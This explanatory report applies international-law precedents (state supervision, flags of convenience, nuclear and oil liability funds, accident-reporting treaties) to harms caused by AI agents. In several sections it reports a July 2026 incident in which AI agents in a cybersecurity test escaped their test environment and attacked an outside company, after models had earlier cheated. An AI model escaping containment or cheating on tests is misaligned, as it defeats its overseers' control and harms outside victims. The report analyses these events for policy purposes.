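The treaty does not define "national activities" or specify which state is the "appropriate" one when several are involved. An AI developer might have its headquarters in one country, rent computers in a second and serve customers in a third, so negotiators of an AI treaty would have to be more precise on both points.

States would find it harder to agree to take responsibility for private AI companies than they did for private space operators in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Few companies operated in space then, and launches were rare and easy to see, so accepting that responsibility carried little risk. For AI, a state would be accepting responsibility for a large existing industry whose products behave unpredictably. States could more easily adopt the treaty's requirement of authorisation and continuing supervision than the responsibility that comes with it. Continuing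 supervision would be especially useful for AI because a model can change after its developer has received a licence.

### Sponsoring a seabed miner

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction needs a state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, wanted to know whether sponsoring a company could ruin it financially if the company caused serious damage. In response, the Authority asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion.

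In February 2011, the judges answered that a sponsoring state must do its utmost to make the company comply, but does not have to guarantee success. The state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures to enforce them, because a contract with the company is not enough. The state also has direct duties, including helping the Authority supervise mining, applying a precautionary approach when the science is uncertain, ensuring that the company assesses environmental impact, and giving victims access to compensation in its courts.

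The sponsoring state is liable only if it failed to meet its own duties and that failure caused the damage. If it took all necessary and appropriate measures, it doesn't have to pay, even if the company cannot pay. The judges recognised that some damage might therefore go uncompensated and suggested a trust fund to cover it.

The judges also refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries, warning that companies would then register in the countries with the weakest rules, which would become sponsoring states "of convenience". The single standard is hard on small governments, which may not have the staff to supervise deep-sea mining, but a state that cannot supervise a mining company can decline to sponsor it. The same reasoning could apply to a small country that invites an AI developer to build a large data centre.

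The opinion is a better model for AI than Article VI, because a careful government can be confident that it will not have to pay for a company's mistakes. But sponsorship controls access to mining only if companies cannot avoid it. In April 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, applied instead to mine under a law of the United States, which has never joined the Convention. For AI, no international body controls access to development at all.

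### Flags of convenience and inspection in port

A shipping company can choose its own supervisor by choosing where to register its ships. The state of registration, called the flag state, must regulate a ship's safety, crew and working conditions. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state, but does not define the term. In 1999, in a case about the tanker Saiga, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states cannot treat a ship's registration as invalid just because this link is weak.

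Many shipowners use flags of convenience, registering their ships in countries with which they have little other connection, often because taxes are lower and labour rules looser. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's registry. A registry that earns fees from ships has a reason not to supervise them too strictly, since their owners can move to another flag.

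In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-registered tanker owned by an American oil company, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Public anger led European maritime authorities to agree on the Paris Memorandum of Understanding in January 1982. The memorandum, which is not a treaty, coordinates inspections that countries already have the right to carry out when foreign ships enter their ports.

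Port states check a ship's certificates and condition against international conventions, even if its flag state has not joined them. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban a ship after repeated detentions. They share inspection results in a database and publish lists that rank flag states by their ships' detention records. Ships from low-ranking flags are inspected more often, which delays them and costs their owners money. A flag state therefore has a commercial reason to supervise its ships better.

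Under the Paris Memorandum, the share of inspections that led to a detention fell from about 9 per cent in 2001 to under 5 per cent in 2005, and was around 4 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Since 2011 the authorities have concentrated on riskier ships, so the later figures may understate the improvement. Governments also tightened the rules for tankers after two more disasters off France and Spain, so port inspection was not the only cause. Still, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now on the list of well-performing flags, which suggests that open registries can improve when other states penalise bad ones.

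Port inspections only partly solve the problem. Some old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil avoid European ports and sail under false registrations. Inspectors also see ships only in port, so they can find a broken lifeboat more easily than a captain's bad habits at sea.

### Who should supervise an AI developer

Some lawyers already apply these ideas to AI. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that governments should not overlook existing law while they discuss new treaties. On this view, a state arguably has a duty of due diligence when it lets companies develop or deploy AI agents on its territory. The duty would cover harm to other states and to people and companies abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody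 misuses it.

The article also concedes that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, whereas AI agents may act unpredictably. The break-in of July 2026 has made it harder for a state to argue that such harm was unforeseeable. A government may still be unable to predict which servers an agent will enter, but it now knows that agents in a cybersecurity test can leave their test environment and attack outsiders.

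Existing law does not specify which state must supervise. The developer's home state can license the company, question its managers and fine it. The state that hosts the data centre can inspect it and, if necessary, order the operator to shut down the computers. A treaty could give the home state the main responsibility, as Article VI and the seabed rules tend to do, but require the host state to act in an emergency. The treaty would have to set out each state's duties, as the Montreux Document does.

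A country where people use a model could act like a port state and refuse access to its market unless the developer passes an inspection, whatever the home state requires. The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models there. But ships have to call at ports to earn money, while an AI model can cause damage before it reaches any market, as happened in July. For such a model, the closest equivalent to a port is the data centre where it runs.

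### Duties for data centres and cloud providers

*From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states carry out their duty of due diligence through computing providers, the companies that own the computers. Providers can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access. Governments would require them to take measures in proportion to the danger, what the provider knows and how much control it has over the customer. A provider might have to report certain high-risk activities or suspend a customer. The paper does not claim that international law binds providers directly. Its proposal builds on work by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who suggested in 2023 that providers of large-scale computing should have to know their customers, as banks do.

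Supervising data centres as well as developers has some advantages over supervising developers alone. Large data centres are relatively few, use a lot of electricity and take years to move. A developer can also lose track of its agents while the data centre's operator still controls the machines they run on. If an agent starts sending large amounts of traffic to a foreign hospital, the operator may notice before the developer does.

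But a provider may not be able to tell a dangerous test from an ordinary one, because customers often encrypt their work and want to keep it confidential. Identifying the customer would have done little to prevent the July attack, because OpenAI's identity was already known. Monitoring outgoing connections and being able to suspend them would have been more useful. In the hypothetical, the company runs the agents on its own computers, so there is no separate provider to do this. State A would have to impose the same duties on the company and arrange for someone independent to check that it meets them.

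### Whether an AI intrusion counts as harm

The environmental cases dealt with fumes, water pollution and other physical damage. The prevention articles cover only activities that may cause harm through their "physical consequences". If State B relied on them, State A could reply that copying data is not physical harm. An attack that shuts down a power grid would fit the articles much better, and a service interruption that endangers patients might also qualify.

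The Corfu Channel principle does not depend on physical pollution, but governments disagree about how it applies online. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) reports that a UN expert group agreed in 2015 on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out by computer. France, Germany and the Netherlands consider the underlying duty binding, while the United States, Britain and Israel have not accepted that existing law imposes a binding duty in cyberspace. Because many of the leading frontier AI developers are American, the US position is a serious problem for any claim that states have a binding duty to supervise them.

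The wording is also hard to apply to private companies, which do not normally commit internationally wrongful acts because most international obligations bind states. Governments presumably mean an act that would be wrongful if a state carried it out, but they disagree about whether unauthorised entry violates sovereignty. Digital Watch reported that, at the end of a five-year UN process on cyber security, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft text did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence and other legal questions.

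State B's best argument is that the service was disrupted. It would be much harder to show that State A had a duty to prevent agents from copying a few unimportant files. States could settle the matter by agreeing that serious interference with hospitals, power supplies and similar services counts as significant harm, even without physical damage.

### What a government can be expected to know

State A could also argue that it did not know what the company's agents could do. In 2021 another UN expert group said a state has the relevant knowledge if it is aware of a wrongful act or has received notice in good faith. The group expected states to take reasonable steps to detect and stop such acts but did not require them to monitor all computer activity on their territory, according to UNIDIR.

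A government can find out which companies are training the most capable models and require them to report dangerous behaviour, even though it cannot reasonably be expected to read every message that AI agents exchange. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) notes that models had cheated before July, but that this became known only after they harmed an outside company. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, uses the incident to argue for international cooperation. It also shows why a reporting duty matters, because the developer had warning signs inside its own systems, and a government that had required it to report them could have asked questions earlier.

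A state should not be able to avoid responsibility by choosing not to learn about a risk. Before a state allows a risky factory, it must have the environmental impact assessed. It could similarly be required to obtain a risk assessment before it allows a test of agents with strong hacking skills. Schmid and Erceiş caution that lawyers still dispute whether the general duty includes prevention or only requires a state to stop harm it knows about. In the environmental cases, the duty clearly includes prevention. A treaty or an accepted practice of issuing licences would help to remove the doubt for AI.

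A court could also expect more of the United States, Britain and China, which have experts who can test frontier models, than of a state with a handful of digital officials. Oyarzábal would take such differences in capacity into account and connects them with a need for international cooperation. But if the standard is too low for poorer states, developers will have a reason to move there. Richer countries could prevent this by lending inspectors and sharing test results, though every host state would still have to ensure that someone competent had checked the system.

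### Developers that move abroad

A shipowner can change flags by filing papers and paying a fee. A frontier developer would find it harder to move its whole operation, which depends on specialised staff, scarce chips and data centres that cost billions of dollars. This gives home states more leverage over developers than flag states such as Liberia or Panama have over shipowners. However, a developer could avoid supervision of a dangerous test by renting computers in a more permissive country while keeping the rest of its operation at home.

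As Swarm's unauthorised launch illustrates, a home state can regulate its companies' conduct abroad and punish them at home. It could require a developer to get permission for certain tests wherever the computers are. This would not work if the home state wanted to attract developers with weak rules or feared that strict rules would help a foreign rival.

Other states could then use access to their markets, chips or cloud services as pressure, much as European ports put pressure on lax flag states. They would first need to agree on minimum standards. Port inspectors could enforce international conventions on lifeboats, hull strength and pollution, but there is no comparable list of tests for frontier models. Without agreed standards, inspectors might treat similar developers differently or favour companies from their own country. A small group of states with large markets and much of the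 world's computing power could start without universal agreement, as the Paris Memorandum also began as a regional arrangement.

### What State A had to do

Suppose State A accepts a duty of due diligence for cyber operations, and the company's test takes place after the July incident has become public. State A should already have known which companies on its territory test large numbers of agents that can break into computers. A reasonable government would require those companies to assess the risk, isolate the agents, keep logs that the agents cannot alter, and have the test monitored by someone who can stop it. The government would also need enough expert staff to check the most dangerous tests, and a law allowing those staff to stop them. State A could not use the lack of such a law as an excuse, just as Britain could not in the Alabama arbitration.

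If State A had inspected the company properly and the company had hidden a serious fault, State A might not have breached its duty. The case against it would be much stronger if the company had reported earlier escapes and officials had done nothing.

State A's duties change when it learns of the intrusion. State B should send a warning with the affected addresses, the times of the attacks and any evidence linking them to the company. State A may investigate before accepting State B's account, but it should not wait for a full explanation while the service is down. It should contact the company at once, order it to stop the agents and preserve the logs, and tell State B what it knows. If agents might have reached other countries, State A should warn those countries too.

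The company in the hypothetical needs several days to stop the agents. If State A helped throughout and nobody could have acted faster, it has met its duty since receiving the warning. If its officials took three days to call the company, State A has probably breached that duty, even though they did not know about the test beforehand.

State B would still have to show that this failure caused its losses. In the Bosnian case, the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, but ordered no compensation because it could not conclude that proper action by Serbia would have prevented the killings. State B could more easily recover the cost of a delay if it could show from the logs that a single order on the first day would have stopped the agents. Without such evidence, State B might win its case but receive no compensation.

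## Who pays when a dangerous activity goes wrong

Under a duty of care, State B's hospitals and businesses bear their own losses if State A was careful, or if State B cannot prove that State A was careless. Governments wanted victims of reactor accidents, oil spills and falling satellites to have a stronger claim, so they agreed on treaties that settle in advance who pays and how much, even if nobody did anything wrong.

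### How hazard treaties work

Most of these treaties combine strict liability, channelling, a liability cap, compulsory insurance and additional money for damage above the cap. Each part solves a problem but also weakens someone's reason to be careful.

Strict liability is a duty to pay for damage even if no one proves fault. It lets a fishing village claim compensation for an oil spill without investigating what happened on the tanker's bridge, which it has no way to do. People who expect compensation whatever happens may take fewer precautions, so the oil treaty lets a court reduce the payment to a victim whose own negligence contributed to the damage.

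Channelling places all liability for an accident on one party named in advance, such as the operator of a reactor or the registered owner of a ship. Victims know whom to sue, and only one company has to insure the risk. However, a company that supplies valves for reactors has less reason to check them if nobody can sue it. India tried to avoid this in 2010 with a law that let reactor operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. No American company built a reactor there afterwards, and India's parliament largely dropped the rule in December 2025.

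With a cap on liability, an insurer knows the most it can lose, and a company can borrow money for a project whose worst accident could otherwise bankrupt it. But once the damage exceeds the cap, the operator has no financial reason to prevent more, because it pays the same amount however large the accident becomes.

Compulsory insurance ensures there is money for victims even if the company fails. The insurer can also inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. If it does neither, insurance just makes accidents cheaper for the company. A further layer of compensation, which the industry or governments pay for, protects the victims of the worst accidents, but careful and careless companies usually contribute at the same rate.

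### Nuclear accidents

Western European states adopted the Paris Convention on nuclear liability in 1960, and the Vienna Convention followed in 1963 for countries elsewhere. Both make the reactor's operator alone liable for damage, whether or not it was at fault. The original liability limits were very low. The Vienna Convention let states cap an operator's liability at $5 million, with the dollar valued at the 1963 gold price.

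An amended Paris Convention took effect in January 2022 and raised nuclear operators' minimum liability to €700 million. Under the companion Brussels Convention, the state where the reactor stands contributes up to €500 million more, and all the member states together contribute up to another €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. Governments had agreed on these changes in 2004. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), one reason for the 18-year delay was that insurers were reluctant to cover environmental restoration, or injury claims made up to 30 years after an accident. British insurers still cannot fully cover the late injury claims, so the government sells operators an indemnity for them, as Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026) describes.

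Liability limits differ widely between countries, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) shows. France applies the €700 million minimum. Britain's limit is rising by €100 million a year and will reach €1.2 billion in January 2027. The agency's latest figure for China, from 2011, is 300 million yuan, or roughly $40 million.

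In the United States, each large nuclear reactor carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all 94 reactors must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $15.35 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of its competitors' reactors.

The treaties protect victims only if their country and the country where the accident happens are linked by treaty. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris Convention nor the Vienna Convention. Victims abroad therefore had no treaty claim against the operator. Radioactive rain led Britain to restrict sheep sales from thousands of farms, in some cases until 2012, and British taxpayers compensated the farmers. No government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union. Governments later adopted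 treaties on accident notification and assistance, and a 1988 protocol that lets victims in Vienna countries claim under the Paris Convention and vice versa.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 showed how small the caps are. Japan had not joined a liability treaty, and its law set no cap but required the operator, TEPCO, to hold only ¥120 billion of financial security per site. By April 2025, TEPCO had paid out about ¥11.55 trillion, including decontamination costs, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). That is 96 times the required security and roughly a hundred times the French cap. The total bill is much higher because it also includes dismantling the reactors. In 2016, the government raised its estimate of that bill from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima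 nuclear disaster* (2022).

TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but the company did not have enough money to pay what it owed. The government provided more than ¥10 trillion, and Japan's Board of Audit warned that repayment might take more than 40 years (Associated Press, 2022). Japanese victims received far more than they would have under a French-style cap, but only because the state decided to keep the company from failing.

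### An oil spill in three layers

The oil treaties provide the most experience with compensation funds. They set amounts in special drawing rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.44 in 2026.

Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a tanker's registered owner is strictly liable for oil pollution damage, up to a cap that depends on the ship's size. The cap is 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR (IOPC Funds, *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage*, 2025). Owners lose the cap if they caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must be insured, and victims can claim directly from the insurer.

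If the owner's share is not enough, the 1992 Fund pays the rest, up to a total of 203 million SDR. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay for the Fund in proportion to how much they receive. After the tanker Prestige caused damage off Spain and France that far exceeded the limits then in force, governments created an optional Supplementary Fund in 2003, which raises that limit to 750 million SDR.

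Suppose a tanker of the largest class causes 500 million SDR (about $720 million) of damage in a country that belongs to both funds. The owner's insurer pays 89.77 million, the 1992 Fund pays 113.23 million, and the Supplementary Fund pays the remaining 297 million. Oil companies would bear most of the cost, so most shipowners have voluntarily agreed to refund half of what the Supplementary Fund pays (IOPC Funds, *Explanatory Note*, 2025).

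| Who pays | At first (million SDR) | After the refund (million SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and insurer | 89.77 | 238.27 |
| Oil receivers, through the 1992 Fund | 113.23 | 113.23 |
| Oil receivers, through the Supplementary Fund | 297.00 | 148.50 |
| Total | 500.00 | 500.00 |

If the country belonged only to the 1992 Fund, victims would share 203 million SDR and each would recover about 41 per cent of their loss. So far, no spill has been large enough to involve the Supplementary Fund.

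The system has paid about $1 billion in compensation for nearly 160 incidents. It also works for people with small claims. The tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in February 2023, and by the end of 2025 almost 37,000 claimants, most of them in fishing, had received a payment, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

A barge called the Gulfstream capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still do not know who owned it or where it was registered. Authorities in Angola seized the tug that had been towing it, but the tug escaped. The 1992 Fund paid the victims anyway, because its coverage depends on where the damage occurs. This is good for victims but less good for deterrence, since honest oil companies paid in place of an owner who disappeared. IOPC Funds now warns about the growing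 "dark fleet" of uninsured and unsafe ships.

The United States has never joined the 1992 Fund and relies on its own law and fund. China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The system works without the United States and mainland China because the oil companies that pay for it are in the member states.

### Cosmos 954

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a "launching state" absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The term covers a state that launches an object or arranges the launch, and a state whose territory or facility is used for it (*Convention on International Liability for Damage*, published by Japan's space agency, JAXA). Several states can therefore be liable for the same satellite, even if a private company owns it. Governments often pass the cost on. The United States, for example, can require launch companies to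 buy up to $500 million of insurance.

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canada spent almost C$14 million on finding and removing the debris and claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the documents in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). *After the Fall*, a legal analysis of the case, explains that Canada left out costs it would have had anyway, such as regular salaries. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly accepting liability.

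Canada recovered half of its claim and about a fifth of its costs, more than three years after the crash. Its bargaining position was weak because the convention provides only for a claims commission, whose decision is binding only if both sides agree to be bound. The case remains the only formal claim under the convention, according to Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention*.

Most of Canada's costs came from searching a vast area for fragments. After an AI intrusion, State B might similarly spend more on checking its computers than on repairing them. Canada argued that contaminating land counted as damage to property, but the settlement did not resolve the question. An AI treaty should explicitly cover search costs.

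### Liability treaties that states did not join

Apart from the oil and nuclear treaties, most attempts to create international liability have failed. The 1999 Basel Protocol would have made exporters, and later the companies disposing of the waste, liable for accidents involving hazardous waste shipped across borders. It needs 20 ratifications, but only about a dozen states have joined, none of them a major industrial exporter. No state has ratified the Council of Europe's 1993 Lugano Convention on activities dangerous to the environment, and only one has ratified a 2003 protocol on industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers.

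A treaty on hazardous cargoes such as chemicals and liquefied gas almost belonged on this list. Governments adopted it in 1996 and simplified it in 2010, partly because few of them had managed to report how much cargo their companies received. It met its conditions for entry into force in May 2026, according to IMO's *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027* (2026), and will take effect on 29 November 2027, 31 years after its adoption.

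These treaties imposed costs on exporting states and brought them little benefit. Tanker owners and oil companies, by contrast, already faced claims in many national courts and public anger after large spills. A treaty gave them one predictable limit on their liability. Reactor builders would not sell abroad without protection from lawsuits. The failed treaties also covered a wide range of activities and substances, which made it harder for insurers to calculate their exposure.

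In 2006 the International Law Commission gathered the common elements into principles on allocating loss from hazardous activities. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, make the operator liable without proof of fault, require insurance and, where appropriate, set up industry funds. The UN General Assembly took note of them, but they are still soft law 20 years later.

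### Who counts as the operator of an AI agent

Channelling liability to a single party requires an obvious choice of party. A nuclear reactor has one licensed operator, but an AI agent may run on one company's model, in a second company's data centre, for a third company's customer.

The Commission's 2006 principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity when the accident happens. This definition would work badly after a loss of control, where liability matters most, because every company involved could say that it was no longer in command. The Paris Convention avoids this problem by letting a public authority designate the operator beforehand. Governments could do the same for AI by requiring every developer or provider of powerful agents to register as the liable party before running them.

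The developer should clearly be liable for harm caused by an internal test. When a business uses a developer's agents through an online service, the developer is still the better choice, because it can insure against claims involving all its customers together and can change the model. But if the developer always paid, customers would have little reason to restrict their agents' access. The oil treaty addresses this problem by letting the shipowner recover money from others afterwards. Similarly, a developer could compensate the victims, then sue a customer who had switched off the safeguards. The nuclear treaties mostly rule out such claims unless a contract provides for them or someone caused the damage intentionally.

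Liability is harder to assign for models with public weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. After a developer publishes them, it cannot recall the model or see who is using it. The person who runs a dangerous copy may be anonymous and uninsured, like the owner of the Gulfstream. Few companies would publish weights, even for models that do little harm, if they stayed liable forever, but exempting them completely would let companies avoid the liability system by publishing. A compromise would be to hold the developer liable for a fixed number of years, and only for models above a certain level of capability, with an industry fund covering the rest.

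Under the original Vienna Convention, an operator remained liable for nuclear material stolen from it, although claims expired no later than 20 years after the theft. A similar rule for stolen model weights would give AI developers a strong reason to improve their security.

### Insurance without a record of losses

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and no AI accident has yet caused losses comparable to Fukushima's. But insurers have covered new risks before. When the US Congress passed its nuclear liability law in 1957, American insurers had no history of commercial reactor accidents. They pooled their resources to offer $60 million in coverage per reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

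A cap and a pool can therefore make an unfamiliar risk insurable, but they don't help the insurer judge whether the premium is right. A premium that is too low rewards careless companies. Tankers usually sink one at a time, whereas one flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. Many insurers evidently want to avoid the risk, or at least to charge for it separately.

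Cristian Trout proposes applying the nuclear liability model to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), one of the studies in Hatz's review. Developers of frontier models would have strict, exclusive but limited liability for the most serious AI accidents, and would have to carry insurance to cover it. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and push for better regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. For disasters too large for private insurers, Trout suggests in a companion paper that governments charge developers a risk-based fee and act as the insurer of last resort.

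Gabriel Weil is less willing to limit what developers pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil points out that no company or insurer could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter developers from risking one. The paper proposes that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The July attack on Hugging Face might justify such damages, since its direct cost was probably small compared with what the same agents could have done to a hospital. But hazard treaties provide only for compensation, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce foreign punitive awards. The proposal would therefore work better within one country than in a treaty.

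A cap on liability subsidises risk to the extent that someone other than the company pays for losses above it. In 2008 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that this subsidy was worth less than 1 per cent of the cost of new nuclear power, but such estimates depend on how likely a very large accident is, and nobody can make a credible estimate for frontier AI. Leading developers can also raise tens of billions of dollars, so a cap of a few hundred million would protect them from losses they could afford. A sensible cap would be high, increase with the capability or scale of the system, and not apply if the company had been reckless. The oil treaty's definition of recklessness is too narrow for this purpose because it requires knowledge that damage would probably result, so a developer who thought a disaster was only 10 per cent likely would still benefit from the cap.

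### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a proven fault had caused the harm. The proposal did not include strict liability, caps or a fund. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If EU members could not agree on these modest rules, a global treaty with strict liability will be difficult to negotiate.

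A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, with no cap on their liability. But only individuals can claim, mainly for injury, property damage and loss of private data. The agents in OpenAI's July test were running internally, so a victim would also have struggled to show that they were a product on the market.

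### State B's claim under a layered treaty

Suppose State A and State B both belong to an AI treaty modelled on these precedents. The treaty makes the developer strictly liable for up to $300 million and requires it to insure that amount. An industry-financed fund covers damage above that, up to a total of $1 billion, and governments cover up to $500 million more. The intrusion costs State B's hospitals, companies and public agencies $1.2 billion. The developer's insurer pays $300 million, the fund $700 million and the governments $200 million. State B does not have to prove that the developer was careless or that State A supervised it badly.

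The treaty would also have to specify which courts hear the claims. Nuclear cases normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened, which for an AI intrusion might mean State A. Oil spill cases go to the courts of the country that suffered the damage. The oil rule is better for State B's hospitals, which could sue at home and claim directly from the insurer.

If a laboratory in State A's defence ministry ran the agents, the claim might fail, because governments usually exempt their armed forces from liability. The oil treaties, for example, do not cover spills from warships. The space convention has no such exemption, and Cosmos 954 was a military satellite, but governments would be more reluctant to accept liability for AI systems used in espionage.

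Some losses would remain uncompensated under any of these models. Hazard treaties cover measurable costs, and *Problems and Gaps in the Nuclear Liability Conventions* (2006) criticises the nuclear treaties for providing no compensation for damage to the environment itself when it can't be restored. If the agents copied medical records, the hospitals could recover the cost of identifying which records were copied, but no payment would make those records private again.

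If State A refuses to join, a treaty on the nuclear model would leave victims in State B without compensation, as Chernobyl's foreign victims were. The oil model is more useful because a country that joins is covered for spill damage to its own coast, whatever flag the tanker flies. States that mostly use AI rather than develop it could set up a similar fund among themselves and finance it with a levy on AI services sold in their markets. Foreign developers would have to contribute to do business there, and State B's hospitals would receive compensation even if State A's government and the company refused to pay.

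## Reporting and investigating accidents

Compensation may take years to reach State B's hospitals. A warning on the first day could limit the damage, and an investigation could help prevent a repeat, but the evidence for both is on the company's computers in State A. Governments have faced this problem with reactors, aircraft and epidemics, where the country that first learns of an accident or outbreak often has reasons to keep quiet. They created three reporting systems, run through the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO).

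| | Nuclear accidents | Air accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | A death, serious injury, major damage or missing aircraft, or a serious near miss | An event that may become an international health emergency |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The states that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft, and usually ICAO | WHO |
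| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "With a minimum of delay" | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| Protection for the reporter | The state may supply details in confidence | The inquiry may not assign blame, and states restrict the use of its records | WHO at first limits who sees the report, and the rules discourage travel bans |

### A treaty five months after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected fallout on a worker's shoes. On 26 September, governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force a month later.

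After fallout spread over much of Europe, every government could see why it needed a warning, and the Soviet Union wanted to repair its reputation. The experts who met in Vienna in the summer of 1986 could build on reporting guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985. The treaty could enter into force once three states consented, which they could do by signature alone, and other states could apply it provisionally.

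The convention was also quick to negotiate because it requires little. It sets no safety standards and doesn't make anyone pay for damage. States must report accidents at reactors and other listed facilities, including private ones, but can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. After the first notice, the state must supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather that will carry it. Each party must keep a contact point available around the clock. But the state where the accident happens judges whether the release could matter abroad, and the IAEA has no power under the convention to investigate.

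Since 1990, governments have also used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an accident is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7. An event in which safeguards failed but nobody was harmed can still reach level 3. Each country rates its own accidents, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima a 4 and took a month to raise it to 7.

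### Aviation's inquiries without blame

ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), which supplements the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, sets the rules for air accidents. An investigation's sole objective is to prevent accidents, and it must be separate from any proceedings to establish blame or liability. The investigating authority is entitled to see all the evidence without delay, and it must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the crash.

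The state where the accident happens leads the investigation. If a Brazilian-built aircraft belonging to a Kenyan airline crashes in Uganda, Uganda investigates, and Kenya and Brazil can each appoint a representative to examine the wreckage and help analyse the causes. If German citizens died in the crash, Germany can send an expert with narrower rights. The expert can visit the scene, see facts approved for public release, follow the investigation's progress and receive the final report.

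The investigating state must normally send a preliminary report to the other states involved within 30 days. It can keep this report confidential, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The state should publish the final report within twelve months if possible, and if the report is late, it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Governments that receive a safety recommendation have 90 days to explain what action they will take or their reasons for taking none.

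These deadlines work only if states apply them. In 2023 the airline association IATA complained that fewer than half of the reports required over the previous five years met the standards for thoroughness and timeliness. ICAO cannot step in on its own, because its officials join an investigation only when the responsible state asks, according to ICAO's *Accident Investigation*.

Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, which differ from accidents "only in the result". Investigators can learn as much from a near-collision between two airliners as from a collision. New provisions on remotely piloted aircraft, which took effect on 26 November 2026, treat the control station and the data link as evidence along with the aircraft. This is a useful precedent for other remotely operated machines.

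### Disease outbreaks and the fear of travel bans

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, national officials assess an unusual outbreak by asking whether its impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it may spread abroad and whether it may lead to travel or trade restrictions. If they answer yes to any two of these questions, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. In urgent cases, officials have up to 48 hours to complete it. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must reply within 24 hours.

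A government that reports an outbreak promptly may suffer economic losses. After India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, and estimates of the losses reach about $2 billion for an outbreak that killed fewer than 60 people. The International Health Regulations therefore require travel restrictions to go no further than necessary, but governments often ignore this rule. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on 24 November 2021, and Britain suspended flights from the country within two days.

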